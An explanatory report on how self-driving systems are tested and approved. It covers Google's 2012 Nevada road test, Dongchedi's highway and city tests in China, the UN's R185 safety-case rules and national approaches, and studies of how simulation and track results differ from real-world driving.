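A pass is stronger evidence of good judgement when systems without it are less likely to pass. In an invented example, half of all candidates have good judgement, and 95 per cent of those pass. If the others know the exam and 90 per cent of them pass, a pass raises the probability of good judgement only from 50 to 51 per cent. If they cannot prepare and only 30 per cent of them pass, it raises the probability to 76 per cent.

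A developer can prepare a system for a test without being dishonest. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warned against training a learned system on the data meant for validating it, which can happen through a simple data-management mistake. A high score may then show little more than familiarity with the test data. A company can also make the test easier without changing its software, by influencing what the test contains.

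### Google's test in Nevada

Nevada tested a Google car on public roads in Las Vegas on 1 May 2012, the first such test by a US state. Mark Harris reconstructed the test in *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*, using the driving log and e-mails that IEEE Spectrum obtained under freedom-of-information law. The car, a Toyota Prius, drove 22 km with Chris Urmson of Google behind the wheel in case anything went wrong. Two officials from Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sat in the back and recorded, for each kind of situation, whether the car had driven itself, needed some assistance or handed over to Urmson.

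The DMV designed the assessment, but Google chose the route, with the DMV's agreement, in an area it had already mapped. Google also set limits on the road and weather conditions. Its cars did not operate in snow, ice or dense fog, and company policy ruled out autonomous driving at railway crossings without signals. Google described roundabouts as particularly challenging, and the car did not have to drive through one.

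The Prius did well in everyday traffic. It stopped for pedestrians, handled four-way stops and merged smoothly onto a freeway. Bruce Breslow, an examiner who ran the DMV, noted that it was perhaps too cautious when approaching some traffic lights.

The unplanned events are better evidence about judgement. A cyclist weaved in front of the car, which dropped back and then passed safely. The car also anticipated a pedestrian running across the street. But when construction work partly blocked the road, it switched between autonomous and manual modes and braked to a halt, and Urmson had to take over. The other examiner, Nancy Wojcik, recorded that the car needed help with some turns. According to Harris, Google's engineers took control twice during the drive.

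The car still passed, and Breslow explained part of the reasoning in an e-mail to colleagues: "We can't fail an applicant for not being able to navigate a traffic circle" if the applicant says that the vehicle can't yet do it. After another drive in Carson City, a DMV committee approved the licence, and the car had its special number plates by 4 May. The licence was for testing, which may be why two human interventions did not rule it out.

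Breslow had a point, because a car that will never drive in snow does not need to pass a snow test. Regulators now express this through the operational design domain. But leaving a condition out of the exam is harmless only if the car is also kept out of that condition afterwards. For some of the conditions that the exam left out, Nevada had only Google's written assurances that its cars could operate safely at roundabouts and had coped well with rain in California.

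Nothing in Harris's account shows that Google tuned its software to the route, and it had less need to because it chose the route itself. Popular Science's *Google vs The DMV*, drawing on other records that Harris obtained, reported that the company also lobbied for different tests from the ones regulators wanted.

### Dongchedi's tests in China

In July 2025 the Chinese car platform Dongchedi ran a much harsher test with the state broadcaster CCTV. According to Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025), Dongchedi closed a real highway for several days to test 36 cars. The cars had driver assistance systems, so the results provide little direct evidence about an ADS.

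The highway test had six scenarios. InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China's Toughest Test Yet* described sudden cut-ins, an aggressive merge, a stationary truck in an unlit construction zone and a dummy wild boar charging across the road. The test also included plain emergency braking, which most cars passed. A second test covered city streets, and Davidson (2025), in *Huge Chinese self-driving test puts 26 cars including Teslas through 234 simulations*, counted nine scenarios with hazards such as scooters and children. The runs used real cars, despite the word "simulations" in the title.

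No car got a perfect score, as ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) reported. Pakistan Today's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* gave these highway results:

| Car | Highway scenarios passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 | 5 |
| Tesla Model X | 5 |
| Denza Z9GT (BYD) | 3 |
| Aito M9 (Huawei-backed) | 3 |
| Xiaomi SU7 | 1 |

Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* reports that Tesla also did best in the city, though it had some problems. Some of the other cars hit the child mannequins.

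The 216 crashes in Electrek's headline on the highway test are almost certainly the number of possible runs (36 cars times six scenarios), since the two Teslas alone passed ten runs. ChinaEVHome counted 183 highway tests, which suggests that some cars did not attempt every scenario.

Each car had roughly one attempt at each scenario. If every car had a 50% chance of passing each of the six scenarios, about four of the 36 would pass five or more by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for Tesla's score because two Teslas passed at least five. The order of the cars in the middle of the ranking could easily change if Dongchedi ran the test again.

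iChongqing reported critics' objections that Dongchedi had not controlled the variables well enough, and allegations of human interference or blocked sensors in some runs. Dongchedi replied that the results showed performance only in specific scenarios, not the systems' overall capability. That is a reasonable answer, but Dongchedi therefore cannot claim to have measured general ability.

Tesla won, so it had little reason to object. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that it had achieved the top results without access to local training data. That is the company's own claim, but if it is true, Tesla was poorly placed to prepare for Chinese roads, and its results would be modest evidence that its abilities carry over to new places. Grace Tao, who runs Tesla's business in the region, said that rankings were not the focus.

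### What changes when an outsider sets the exam

When an outsider sets the test, the candidate can no longer leave out the hard parts. Construction work happened to stop the Google car, while Dongchedi deliberately put a truck in a dark construction zone. An outsider can also publish the failures, whereas those in Nevada became public only after a records request two years later.

A test can be independent and still measure skill rather than judgement. Most of the highway scenarios that InsideEVs described called mainly for prompt detection and braking, so a car with better reactions could have scored higher without anticipating anything. Independent testers also differ in what they value. *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*, a 2025 announcement from the European car-safety rating body Euro NCAP, named Tesla among the makers that could do better.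 Euro NCAP assesses how well drivers understand a system's limits, and it criticised the name and marketing of Tesla's Autopilot.

A test's scenarios also become known once it has been used. Videos of the Dongchedi tests spread widely on Chinese social media. GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025) later reported tests of more than 40 models by the China Automotive Engineering Research Institute, which included forced cut-ins and animals crossing the road, and a finding that the country's systems had improved significantly. The systems may well have improved, but better results on cut-ins and animals could also come from preparation for scenarios that every carmaker had by then been able to watch.

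Test designers usually randomise the cases, as Liu and colleagues do in their licensing test, so that developers can't prepare for specific ones. This works quite well within a scenario. A developer who prepares for every feasible cut-in has built a car that can handle cut-ins, so preparing for the test is mostly the same as learning the skill. The two still differ outside the scenarios, because a developer who knows all 14 scenarios could improve the car's performance in those and neglect other situations, such as a police officer directing traffic.

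Keeping the types of scenario secret would also deal with that, but examiners would need a steady supply of new types. A company that failed would want to see exactly what had happened, to check that the test was fair, and showing it would reveal the type of scenario. Dongchedi's critics raised such questions about fairness.

### Situations that nobody listed

The novelty argument applies even to a secret exam. Koopman and Wagner wrote that the handling of novel, unstructured situations would be hard to assess with any predetermined test. London and Danks attributed the difficulty to the decisions that automation takes over from the driver. A human using ordinary cruise control decides whether the road and traffic suit it, whereas an ADS has to identify the situation itself and then choose suitable behaviour.

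A performance standard for brakes can specify the conditions in which the car must stop. London and Danks argued that nobody can write such a standard for recognising situations, because it would need to list those situations in advance, and they doubted that such a list was possible.

The argument holds for situations that neither the examiner nor the developer has imagined. It is weaker for unfamiliar situations in general, because an exam situation needs to be new only to the system. Koopman gives the example of a truck that has broken down on a two-lane road, leaving drivers to wait for hours or cross the double yellow line. Any experienced driver has met something similar, but the truck would still test how an ADS copes with the unfamiliar if its developers had never considered such a case. Once they have written a rule for stranded trucks, the same case tests only whether the system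 applies that rule correctly.

A narrow operational design domain also reduces the problem. London and Danks accept that the full range of situations is easier to discover for vehicles in highly controlled settings, although even a delivery truck with a few fixed destinations will encounter closed roads and detours. On open city streets, the variety of rare events may be practically unlimited.

On its own, the novelty argument would also count against human driving tests, which are short and predictable. People accept those tests because they trust a 16-year-old to work out what to do when something unexpected happens. The novelty argument therefore depends on the maturity argument, and both would weaken if ADSs built up a long record of handling surprises well. Koopman wrote only that it is unclear how to establish that a self-driving car has the judgement of a 16-year-old, which leaves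 open that it could be done.

### Using a skill test to exclude unfit systems

Cummings often appears alongside Koopman as a critic, but she has mostly complained that the tests are too weak. In 2016 she told senators that developers of self-driving cars were substituting demonstrations for rigorous testing. Google had advertised two million miles without an accident, a distance New York's taxis cover in a day and a half. She wanted evidence of how the cars handled extreme conditions and known problems, such as reading a traffic officer's gestures.

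Two years later she argued that regulators should certify driverless cars as they do human drivers, by performance in an agreed set of tests. Martin (2018), in *When Will Autonomous Vehicles be Safe Enough?*, quoted her saying that "we don't certify drivers' brains cell by cell". She suggested strict vision tests at first, which regulators could relax as the sensors improved.

Her recent work shows how much a plain skill test can reveal. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she described driving cars with hands-free driver assistance towards an inflatable pedestrian at 40 mph on a test track, a couple of hundred times in all. One system on the market could not reliably detect the dummy. A fault that occurs in one run out of 50 has a 98 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 200 runs of one car.

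Acting on such a result requires no theory of judgement, because a car that cannot detect a pedestrian in plain view can hardly anticipate what the pedestrian will do. Koopman agrees that failing a driving test would be a serious problem, and he wants a road test to be part of any approval. Even an exam whose cases are disclosed in advance is useful for this purpose. In the earlier example, where 90 per cent of the systems without judgement could pass, a failure lowers the probability that a system has good judgement from 50 to 33 per cent. If the cases are undisclosed, a failure lowers it to 7 per cent.

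Examiners have to treat failures as failures, which Nevada did not clearly do when a human had to take over. The public also has to know what a pass means. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists do. That may be right, but the familiarity comes from human licences. People who see that a car has passed its driving test may assume that it also has the common sense they expect of a licensed driver, even though the examiner has not checked for it.

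## The case that tests count only within a safety case checked on the road

Koopman objects to a driving test for driverless cars, but he still wants them assessed. He was the main author of the original draft of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. It requires the developer to write a safety case, rather than setting a driving exam with a pass mark, and it lists hazards and common mistakes the case should address. An independent assessor then checks whether the argument is sound.

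A safety case might include the claim that the vehicle yields to pedestrians. A thousand successful track runs with a pedestrian dummy are evidence for this claim, but the developer still has to argue that the dummy moves enough like a person and that the runs cover the kinds of street where the vehicle will drive. If either argument is wrong, the runs no longer support the claim.

On this view, the safety case still has to be checked after the vehicle enters service. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, describes monitoring as a way to validate the assumptions in the safety case and find what needs fixing. It also separates approval of a vehicle type from approval of its deployment in a particular environment. An authority could therefore approve a robotaxi's design but keep it out of a city with trams until the developer had evidence of how it handles them.

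### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two sets of rules that follow this view. They share their technical requirements but belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for countries whose authorities approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties that voted for the global regulation, including China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States, and three that abstained.

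R185 was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's members on 30 July, and they adopt it automatically after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

The rules also require each manufacturer to have a safety management system, with procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them, controlling changes and learning from incidents. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, this system must cover the whole life of the automated driving system, and auditors check it.

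The manufacturer must then test in simulation, on a track and on public roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main paragraphs. The manufacturer must explain how it found and selected its scenarios, which must include ordinary driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, and failures such as a dead sensor. In some scenarios, the ADS should have to begin a fallback. The manufacturer must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide whether it had covered the operational design domain and its boundaries.

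Assessors consider the three kinds of testing together, so a manufacturer with few track runs in heavy rain might compensate with simulation. GlobalAutoRegs records that during earlier drafting, China's expert asked how anyone could ensure that the combination was sufficient. The adopted text requires "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions" but sets no numerical threshold, so the assessor has to judge what is reasonable.

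Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence, but none of the paragraphs it quotes excludes mileage, and road testing is compulsory. The paragraphs more likely mean that a manufacturer cannot offer total mileage as evidence without showing which conditions the miles covered.

Simulation counts only if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that assessors must be able to rely on the results and understand their limits. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU already had criteria for results from virtual tools. These cover what the simulator can do, how closely it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the operational design domain in question. Credibility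 always depends on the simulator's purpose, since a simulator may reproduce braking distances to within a few centimetres but have no usable model of how children behave between parked cars.

Track and road tests have to meet a credibility requirement too, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. A test could fall short if, for example, the track has the wrong road markings or the road trial takes place only at quiet times of day.

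All this evidence goes into the safety case, which must show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The ADS must match or exceed the level of a competent and careful human driver. After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences to the authority. Each vehicle carries a recorder so that investigators can find out what the ADS was doing.

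### Why there is no pass mark

UNECE recorded that the trade bodies for carmakers and parts suppliers welcomed the safety-case approach because it keeps "flexibility for innovation". According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the mandate for the next phase of drafting also calls for performance-based and technology-neutral proposals.

A single exam would also not suit every vehicle, because a motorway lorry and a city shuttle face different hazards. Even the EU's single formula for cut-ins needs a different braking figure when passengers are standing. Manufacturers could prepare vehicles specifically for a fixed exam. But they also have an interest in avoiding pass marks, so their support for safety cases is not evidence that the approach is safer.

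Sidley notes that the authority may require demonstrations, audits or testing in addition to the manufacturer's own tests. In April 2026 the engineering body SAE proposed more specific wording. Under SAE's *ADS* (2026), an assessor could request tests of a situation missing from the manufacturer's evidence, or vary the starting conditions, ranges and environment in tests that the manufacturer had already run. The variations could go up to the edge of the operational design domain, or beyond it to see what the ADS does when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. They would have to be reasonable and within the limits of the test tools.

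That last condition matters for judgement because if the manufacturer's simulator cannot represent a police officer's hand signals, an assessor confined to it cannot test how the vehicle responds to them. The assessor would need to stage the situation on a track or look for it on the road.

Authorities will also need guidance on how to run their own tests. European authorities have approved driverless vehicles under detailed rules since 2022. JRC (2025), from the European Commission's research centre, covers tests by the authority and is already the second addendum to an official interpretation of those rules. The UN rules will have their own guidance, which the forum may adopt in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That is about two months after R185 is due to take effect, so the first applicants may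 have to argue about the meaning of "reasonable coverage" with only a draft to go by.

### One claim worked through

Suppose a developer claims that its robotaxi yields to a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. The braking figures are the same as before. The developer expects pedestrians to come into view at least 10 m ahead, and it programs the car to pass parked vans at 30 km/h.

Simulation comes first because it is cheap and hurts nobody. MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) notes that simulation can also run scenarios too risky or complicated for the real world, and do so faster than real time. The developer varies the size of the van, the pedestrian's speed and the lighting. In every run the car stops in about 8 m, with 2 m to spare.

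On the track, the crew parks a real van and sends out a child dummy. At first the car's cameras pick up only a shoe and part of a head, and the software takes 0.4 seconds longer to recognise a pedestrian than it did in simulation. The car travels another 3.3 m in that time, so it needs 11.2 m to stop and hits the dummy at about 14 km/h.

This one result invalidates the evidence from every simulated run, because they all assumed quick recognition. The developer has to add the delay to the simulator, show that the simulator reproduces the track result, and run the cases again. With the delay included, the car has to pass the van at less than 28 km/h to stop within 10 m. The fix is small, but the developer would not have known it was needed without the track test.

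Developers will always need some tests with the real vehicle, even with a better simulator. The University of York advises that a developer has to validate a simulation before relying heavily on it in a safety case. It also advises that simulation is less suitable for showing resilience to unknown triggering conditions, which are circumstances that set off a failure but that nobody has identified.

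Road testing adds evidence of how the car handles routine situations. Pedestrians rarely step out right in front of a test car, so the developer will see few emergency stops. But the car passes parked vans all day, and the developer can check whether it slowed for each one. Suppose it fails to slow for 12 of 10,000 vans, and nine of the 12 are delivery vans with their hazard lights on, which the software mistook for vehicles waiting in traffic. People are especially likely to step out from behind delivery vans, but the scenario tests missed the error because nobody had thought to include hazard lights.

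A safety case can cover both the judgement to slow for the van and the skill to stop for the dummy, provided the developer writes a separate claim for each. If the only claim is that the car avoids hitting pedestrians, good brakes and a run of lucky drives could hide a lack of judgement for some time.

Several later discoveries could still defeat the claim. Children may run out from gaps where they are visible for only 6 m. A child in a dark coat may be harder to detect than the dummy. Drivers behind may run into the robotaxi when it slows, or a software update may change how it classifies vans. The developer needs to watch for all of these in service and know beforehand which finding would make it withdraw the claim.

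### How national rules compare

Governments combine tests and safety cases in different proportions, and the table gives the main approaches in late 2026.

| Place | Who decides | Role of testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A national approval authority | Track and road tests with some fixed criteria, plus a review of the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management |
| Great Britain | The government, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Evidence that the vehicle meets safety principles pitched at a "careful and competent" human driver |
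| California | The state motor vehicle department, with separate permits for passenger services from the utilities commission | Permits in stages: with a safety driver, without one, then deployment |
| United States (federal) | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | No compulsory federal test of driving competence |
| China | The national government | Rules based on the draft UN text, with more detailed provisions added |

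The EU's rules come closest to a driving exam, but they also require manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use (EUR-Lex). California gives road experience the most formal role, because even a company with an excellent simulator has to move through the state's permit stages in public traffic.

Britain's standard is worded much like the law on careless driving, under which a driver commits an offence if their driving falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver. That is a standard of conduct rather than a statistical comparison, and a vehicle could beat the average crash rate and still drive in ways that no careful person would. The government has been aiming to bring the whole Act into force in 2027.

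The UN rules use almost the same phrase, but manufacturers will have considerable freedom in applying it. The wording proposed in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would allow a manufacturer to compare its ADS with a model of a reference driver, use a behaviour-based approach, or combine several approaches. There is no presumption in the proposal that any one approach is better than the others.

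The United States voted for the global regulation but kept self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, is updating its voluntary guidance, which may cover safety cases and advanced testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The public can comment until July 2027. China also supported the regulation, and its representative told the drafting body that China's own rules would be more detailed.

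### The view that only driverless service tells

The journalist Timothy B. Lee and others take the stricter position that only large-scale driverless service shows how well a system performs. Ammirati similarly said that the true test will come from operational experience, although he was talking about rules that also require plenty of testing beforehand.

One argument for this position is that when a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the ADS would have done next. The developer can replay the moment in simulation, but the result depends on how the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave. If safety drivers take over early, as they should, a trial can make the ADS look better or worse than it would be unsupervised.

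Another argument is that a search through simulated scenarios may find hundreds of faults without showing how often each would cause trouble in ordinary use. Driving in service finds faults roughly in proportion to how often they occur. Frequency matters because a slight misreading of a common junction may do more harm over a year than a severe failure that happens only in a rare combination of conditions.

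Besides the software, running a robotaxi service also tests the company's remote staff, cleaners, maintenance crews and procedures for when several cars get stuck at once. Few of these are present on a test track, and some problems appear only with a large fleet.

One objection to relying on driverless service as the test is that it exposes the public before anyone knows whether the vehicles are safe. Passengers can decide whether to get into a robotaxi, but a child crossing the street has not agreed to take part in the trial. Also, if only driverless service reveals how a vehicle performs, a company has no grounds for believing that its first driverless trip will be safe.

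Supporters can reply that society already accepts something similar with new human drivers, who improve by driving among other people. The comparison is incomplete, because a bad teenage driver drives only one car, while a software fault can be present in every car in a fleet. Supporters can also reply that human drivers will keep killing people during any delay. That is a good argument for a system that is safer than human drivers, but it does not help to decide whether a particular system is safer, which is the point in dispute.

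A better reply is to expand the fleet in steps. Suppose a hidden fault injures someone once in every 500,000 miles, and the company needs three weeks after the first injury to find and remove it. A fleet that drives 20,000 miles a week would take about 25 weeks on average to reveal the fault, but would then cause an average of 0.12 further injuries before the fault was removed. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would reveal the fault much sooner, but would cause an average of 12 further injuries.

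Expanding in steps requires some reason to think the first step is safe enough, and tests are the natural way to get one, so the strict position is hard to defend in full. Tests can justify running 20 cars in one district on dry days without justifying 2,000 cars across a state. A version that accepts this differs little from the view behind the UN rules, except that it relies less on the safety case and more on each stage of service.

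### When the argument persuades too easily

A safety case is an argument by a company that wants permission to sell its product. The company chooses the claims, the coverage targets and, to some extent, the human driver it compares the vehicle with. Even if it does this honestly, it may look harder for evidence that supports the case than for evidence against it.

In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for three decades. As a result, they missed serious design flaws. The disaster is evidence against both careless safety cases and reliance on a long service record alone.

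An assessor who can demand new tests is the main protection, so the SAE proposal addresses a real weakness. It is less clear how demanding the audits will be. Two proposals from July 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would soften the draft guidance on safety management. One would replace the expectation that companies actively develop and maintain staff competence with a reference to the existence and upkeep of training plans. The other would replace "effective communication channels" with a reference to the existence of channels. The stated reason for the second change is streamlining, and it may be no more than that. But an auditor can confirm that a training plan exists without learning whether anyone at the company can recognise a dangerous fault.

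Governments have found other gaps since the vote. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a British paper from October identified requirements in R185 that have no matching assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement. Japan raised the problem that investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure in an end-to-end system or trace its cause. For the van claim, a developer might observe that the car usually slows but be unable to explain why, and would then have little basis for arguing that it will slow beside a kind of van it has never encountered.

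A more basic limitation of monitoring is that a crash report arrives after the crash. The European Commission therefore wants to add leading indicators, such as near misses and risky behaviour, that might warn of trouble earlier. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a Commission proposal to link monitoring results explicitly to corrective action and a review of the approval. Without such links, reports could accumulate while the original approval stayed unchanged.

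The Commission's evidence for leading indicators comes from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

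These are respectable scores, but crashes are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber correct ones. If an indicator of about this quality flagged 80 per cent of crashes and 20 per cent of normal stretches, and one stretch in 10,000 ended in a crash, it would raise about 2,500 alarms for every crash it flagged. It could still help to compare a fleet's driving from one month to the next, if the fleet's risky moments resemble those of human drivers.

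It would also miss the fault in the van example. A robotaxi that passes a delivery van at 50 km/h on an empty street has nobody in front of it, so its following distance and time to collision look perfect. To catch the fault before a child steps out, the developer would have to record the car's speed against how far it could see, which would happen only if somebody had already thought of the danger.

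## Whether a simulated or track result holds for the real vehicle

In the parked-van example, a recognition delay of 0.4 seconds that appeared only on the track invalidated the results of every simulated run. A simulator has to imitate everything the car senses and touches, so such an error can go unnoticed in many places. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish six parts of a test, and simulation can go wrong in any of them.

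| Part of the test | Example of a departure from reality |
|---|---|
| Scene | The real road slopes slightly, but the simulated one is flat |
| Other road users | A simulated pedestrian keeps walking where a real one would stop and look |
| Sensing | The simulated lidar returns fewer points from a person than the real one does |
| Localisation | The simulated car knows its exact position, but the real one relies on satellite signals that drift |
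| Vehicle dynamics | The simulated brakes and tyres grip better than the real ones |
| Computing hardware | The software runs faster on a laboratory computer than on the one in the car |

Researchers have studied some of these parts far more than others. Of the 235 studies in the survey, 105 dealt with sensing and 50 with the realism of surrounding traffic, but only 12 with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Seven dealt with localisation, and two modelled the timing of the computing hardware.

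A small difference in timing can still change a test result. Suppose a pedestrian comes into view 20 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. With the braking figures used earlier, the car stops in about 19.5 m and passes the test. If the real car's computer takes 0.05 seconds longer than the laboratory one, the car travels another 0.7 m before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 6 km/h. At 30 km/h the same delay adds only 0.4 m, and the car still stops with more than 11 m to spare.

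### Why a realistic picture is not enough

A simulator error affects a test's verdict only if it changes how the car drives, and changes it enough to turn a pass into a failure or the reverse. Lambertenghi and colleagues want evidence on both points. Better images may leave the driving unchanged, because the software would have detected a pedestrian in the cruder images too. But a real and a simulated image that look alike to a person may produce different responses in a neural network, so the car may brake for one and not for the other.

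Most published research does not check whether a test's pass or fail result would hold on the road. The October 2026 survey started with 4,195 publications. Of the 235 studies it kept, 179 (76 per cent) proposed ways to reduce the reality gap, and nearly all reported some kind of evaluation. But only 61 used measurements from at least two of four families: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes such as collisions. Nine used at least three families, including three that used all four. Measuring only how closely simulated images resemble real ones does not show whether a car that passes in the simulator would pass on the road. Even a study with all four kinds of measurement may not trace how an error in the image affects the pass or fail result, and the survey could not establish how many did.

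The survey covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it leaves out any measurements that developers have kept private. Some developers may understand their own simulators much better than the literature suggests.

How good a simulator has to be also depends on the test case. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) points out that a simple model of the vehicle's motion may be good enough for one test case while another needs a more complex model. At the time, experts still commonly checked whether simulated data matched measured data by comparing graphs by eye.

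### The same cases in simulation and on a track

The most direct check is to run the same cases in simulation and on a track, then compare the results. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. Their car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

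In the researchers' scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian steps out, hesitates partway across and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. They simulated 1,294 versions and called a run unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian. About 2 per cent were unsafe. They then tested seven of the simulated cases on the track: two that had been unsafe, three that had been safe by a small margin and two that had been safe by a wide margin. They made 23 track runs, using a dummy as the pedestrian.

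| Verdict in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 6 | 17 | 23 |

Five of the eight runs that simulation had predicted to be unsafe were unsafe on the track (62.5 per cent), including one that ended in a collision. Of the 15 it had predicted to be safe, 14 were safe (93.3 per cent). Simulation therefore missed one of the six unsafe track runs (17 per cent).

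These shares depend heavily on which cases go to the track. Cases that were unsafe in simulation made up a third of the track runs but only 2 per cent of the simulated ones. If the team had instead drawn 1,000 cases at random and the same rates had applied, simulation would have flagged 20 cases, of which 12 or 13 would have failed on the track. About 65 of the 980 cases it passed, or one in 15, would also have failed, so simulation would have missed about 84 per cent of the failures.

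The true figure is probably much lower, because the one missed failure came from a case the team had chosen for being close to failing. All five runs of the comfortably safe cases went well, but five runs can easily miss an intermittent fault, so nobody can tell from this study how many failures there were among the cases that looked safe.

Track results also varied between runs of the same case. In the case behind the missed failure, the car's closest distance to the dummy was 1.9 m on the first run, then 6.4 m and 5.7 m on the next two. In another case it ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m. A team that ran each case once and took the track result as the truth could easily have ended up with different entries in the table.

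Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings to find likely causes. In four of the six unsafe runs, Apollo's planning software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Before the collision, its perception software stopped detecting the pedestrian for at least a second. Simulation had thus led the team to a real weakness in how Apollo handles a hesitant pedestrian, which is more a matter of judgement than of braking.

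Apollo 3.5 dates from January 2019, so the percentages are weak evidence about current vehicles or simulators. The study's design remains more relevant than its results. In October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues were still calling for benchmarks of paired simulated and physical runs that report the full table of passes and failures.

### A small car and its virtual copy

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11 m track with no traffic, because full-size cars are expensive to crash. They trained each of three lane-keeping networks twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones. They then disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur and frost, at five strengths each. For each of the 285 combinations of network, effect and strength, they drove one lap in the simulator and one on the real track.

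The physical and virtual cars had equally severe outcomes in 165 combinations (58 per cent). The outcome was worse for the physical car in 76 and for the virtual one in 44. Among 86 laps that the virtual car completed without a fault, the physical car left the road at least briefly in 25, or 29 per cent. A simulated pass was therefore much less reliable here than in the GoMentum study, where one in 15 did not hold for the real vehicle. Some of the difference may come from training, because the virtual and physical cars ran networks trained on different images.

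The same simulator overstated the danger when the researchers added patterns designed to fool the networks. The physical car did no worse than the virtual one in any of these 36 combinations. One network failed in eight of its 12 simulated laps and in none of the physical ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the noise in real images weakens the attack. A stricter pass mark alone would therefore not correct for the simulator's errors, since the simulator understated some dangers and overstated others.

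The study also shows that checking one component at a time can wrongly suggest that driving carries over from one setting to the other. In ordinary driving, the steering commands in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars followed different paths, and the physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections.

The simulator was still useful for deciding what to test physically. The researchers ran each image through a network many times, with random parts of the network switched off, and treated a wide spread of steering commands as a sign of uncertainty. If they had repeated on the real track only the laps where the virtual car's uncertainty was above the median, they would have skipped 44 of the 86 and missed four of the 25 failures.

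### When simulators disagree

The same scenario can also produce different verdicts in two simulators. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran 592 scenarios in both simple and detailed simulators, using two open-source driving systems also used in research vehicles. The simple simulators left out much of the sensing and physics to save time. The verdicts matched in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 per cent for the other.

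Even those figures make the simulators look better than they are, because nearly all the agreement was on passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 per cent of scenarios, and they disagreed in at least 21.5 per cent. So of the scenarios in which at least one simulator reported a failure, both did in at most about 7 per cent.

The choice of simulator could also make the researchers miss a whole class of failures. When they searched for dangerous cut-ins with only the simple simulator, they ran about 600 tests in each of six attempts and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. With the detailed simulator, they found an average of 129 failures per attempt in about half as many tests.

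Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when a simple simulator and a detailed one would agree, so that the detailed one could run only where it was needed. This method found more failures in the same time. But when they reran a sample of the simple simulator's passes in the detailed one, 20 per cent failed in the emergency-braking scenario and 16 per cent in the motorway scenario.

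The study treated the detailed simulator as the truth and tested no real vehicle. A disagreement between the two simulators proves only that at least one is wrong about the case, and agreement does not prove that both are right. For example, if neither includes a pedestrian who turns back halfway across the road, they can agree about every crossing and both miss that case.

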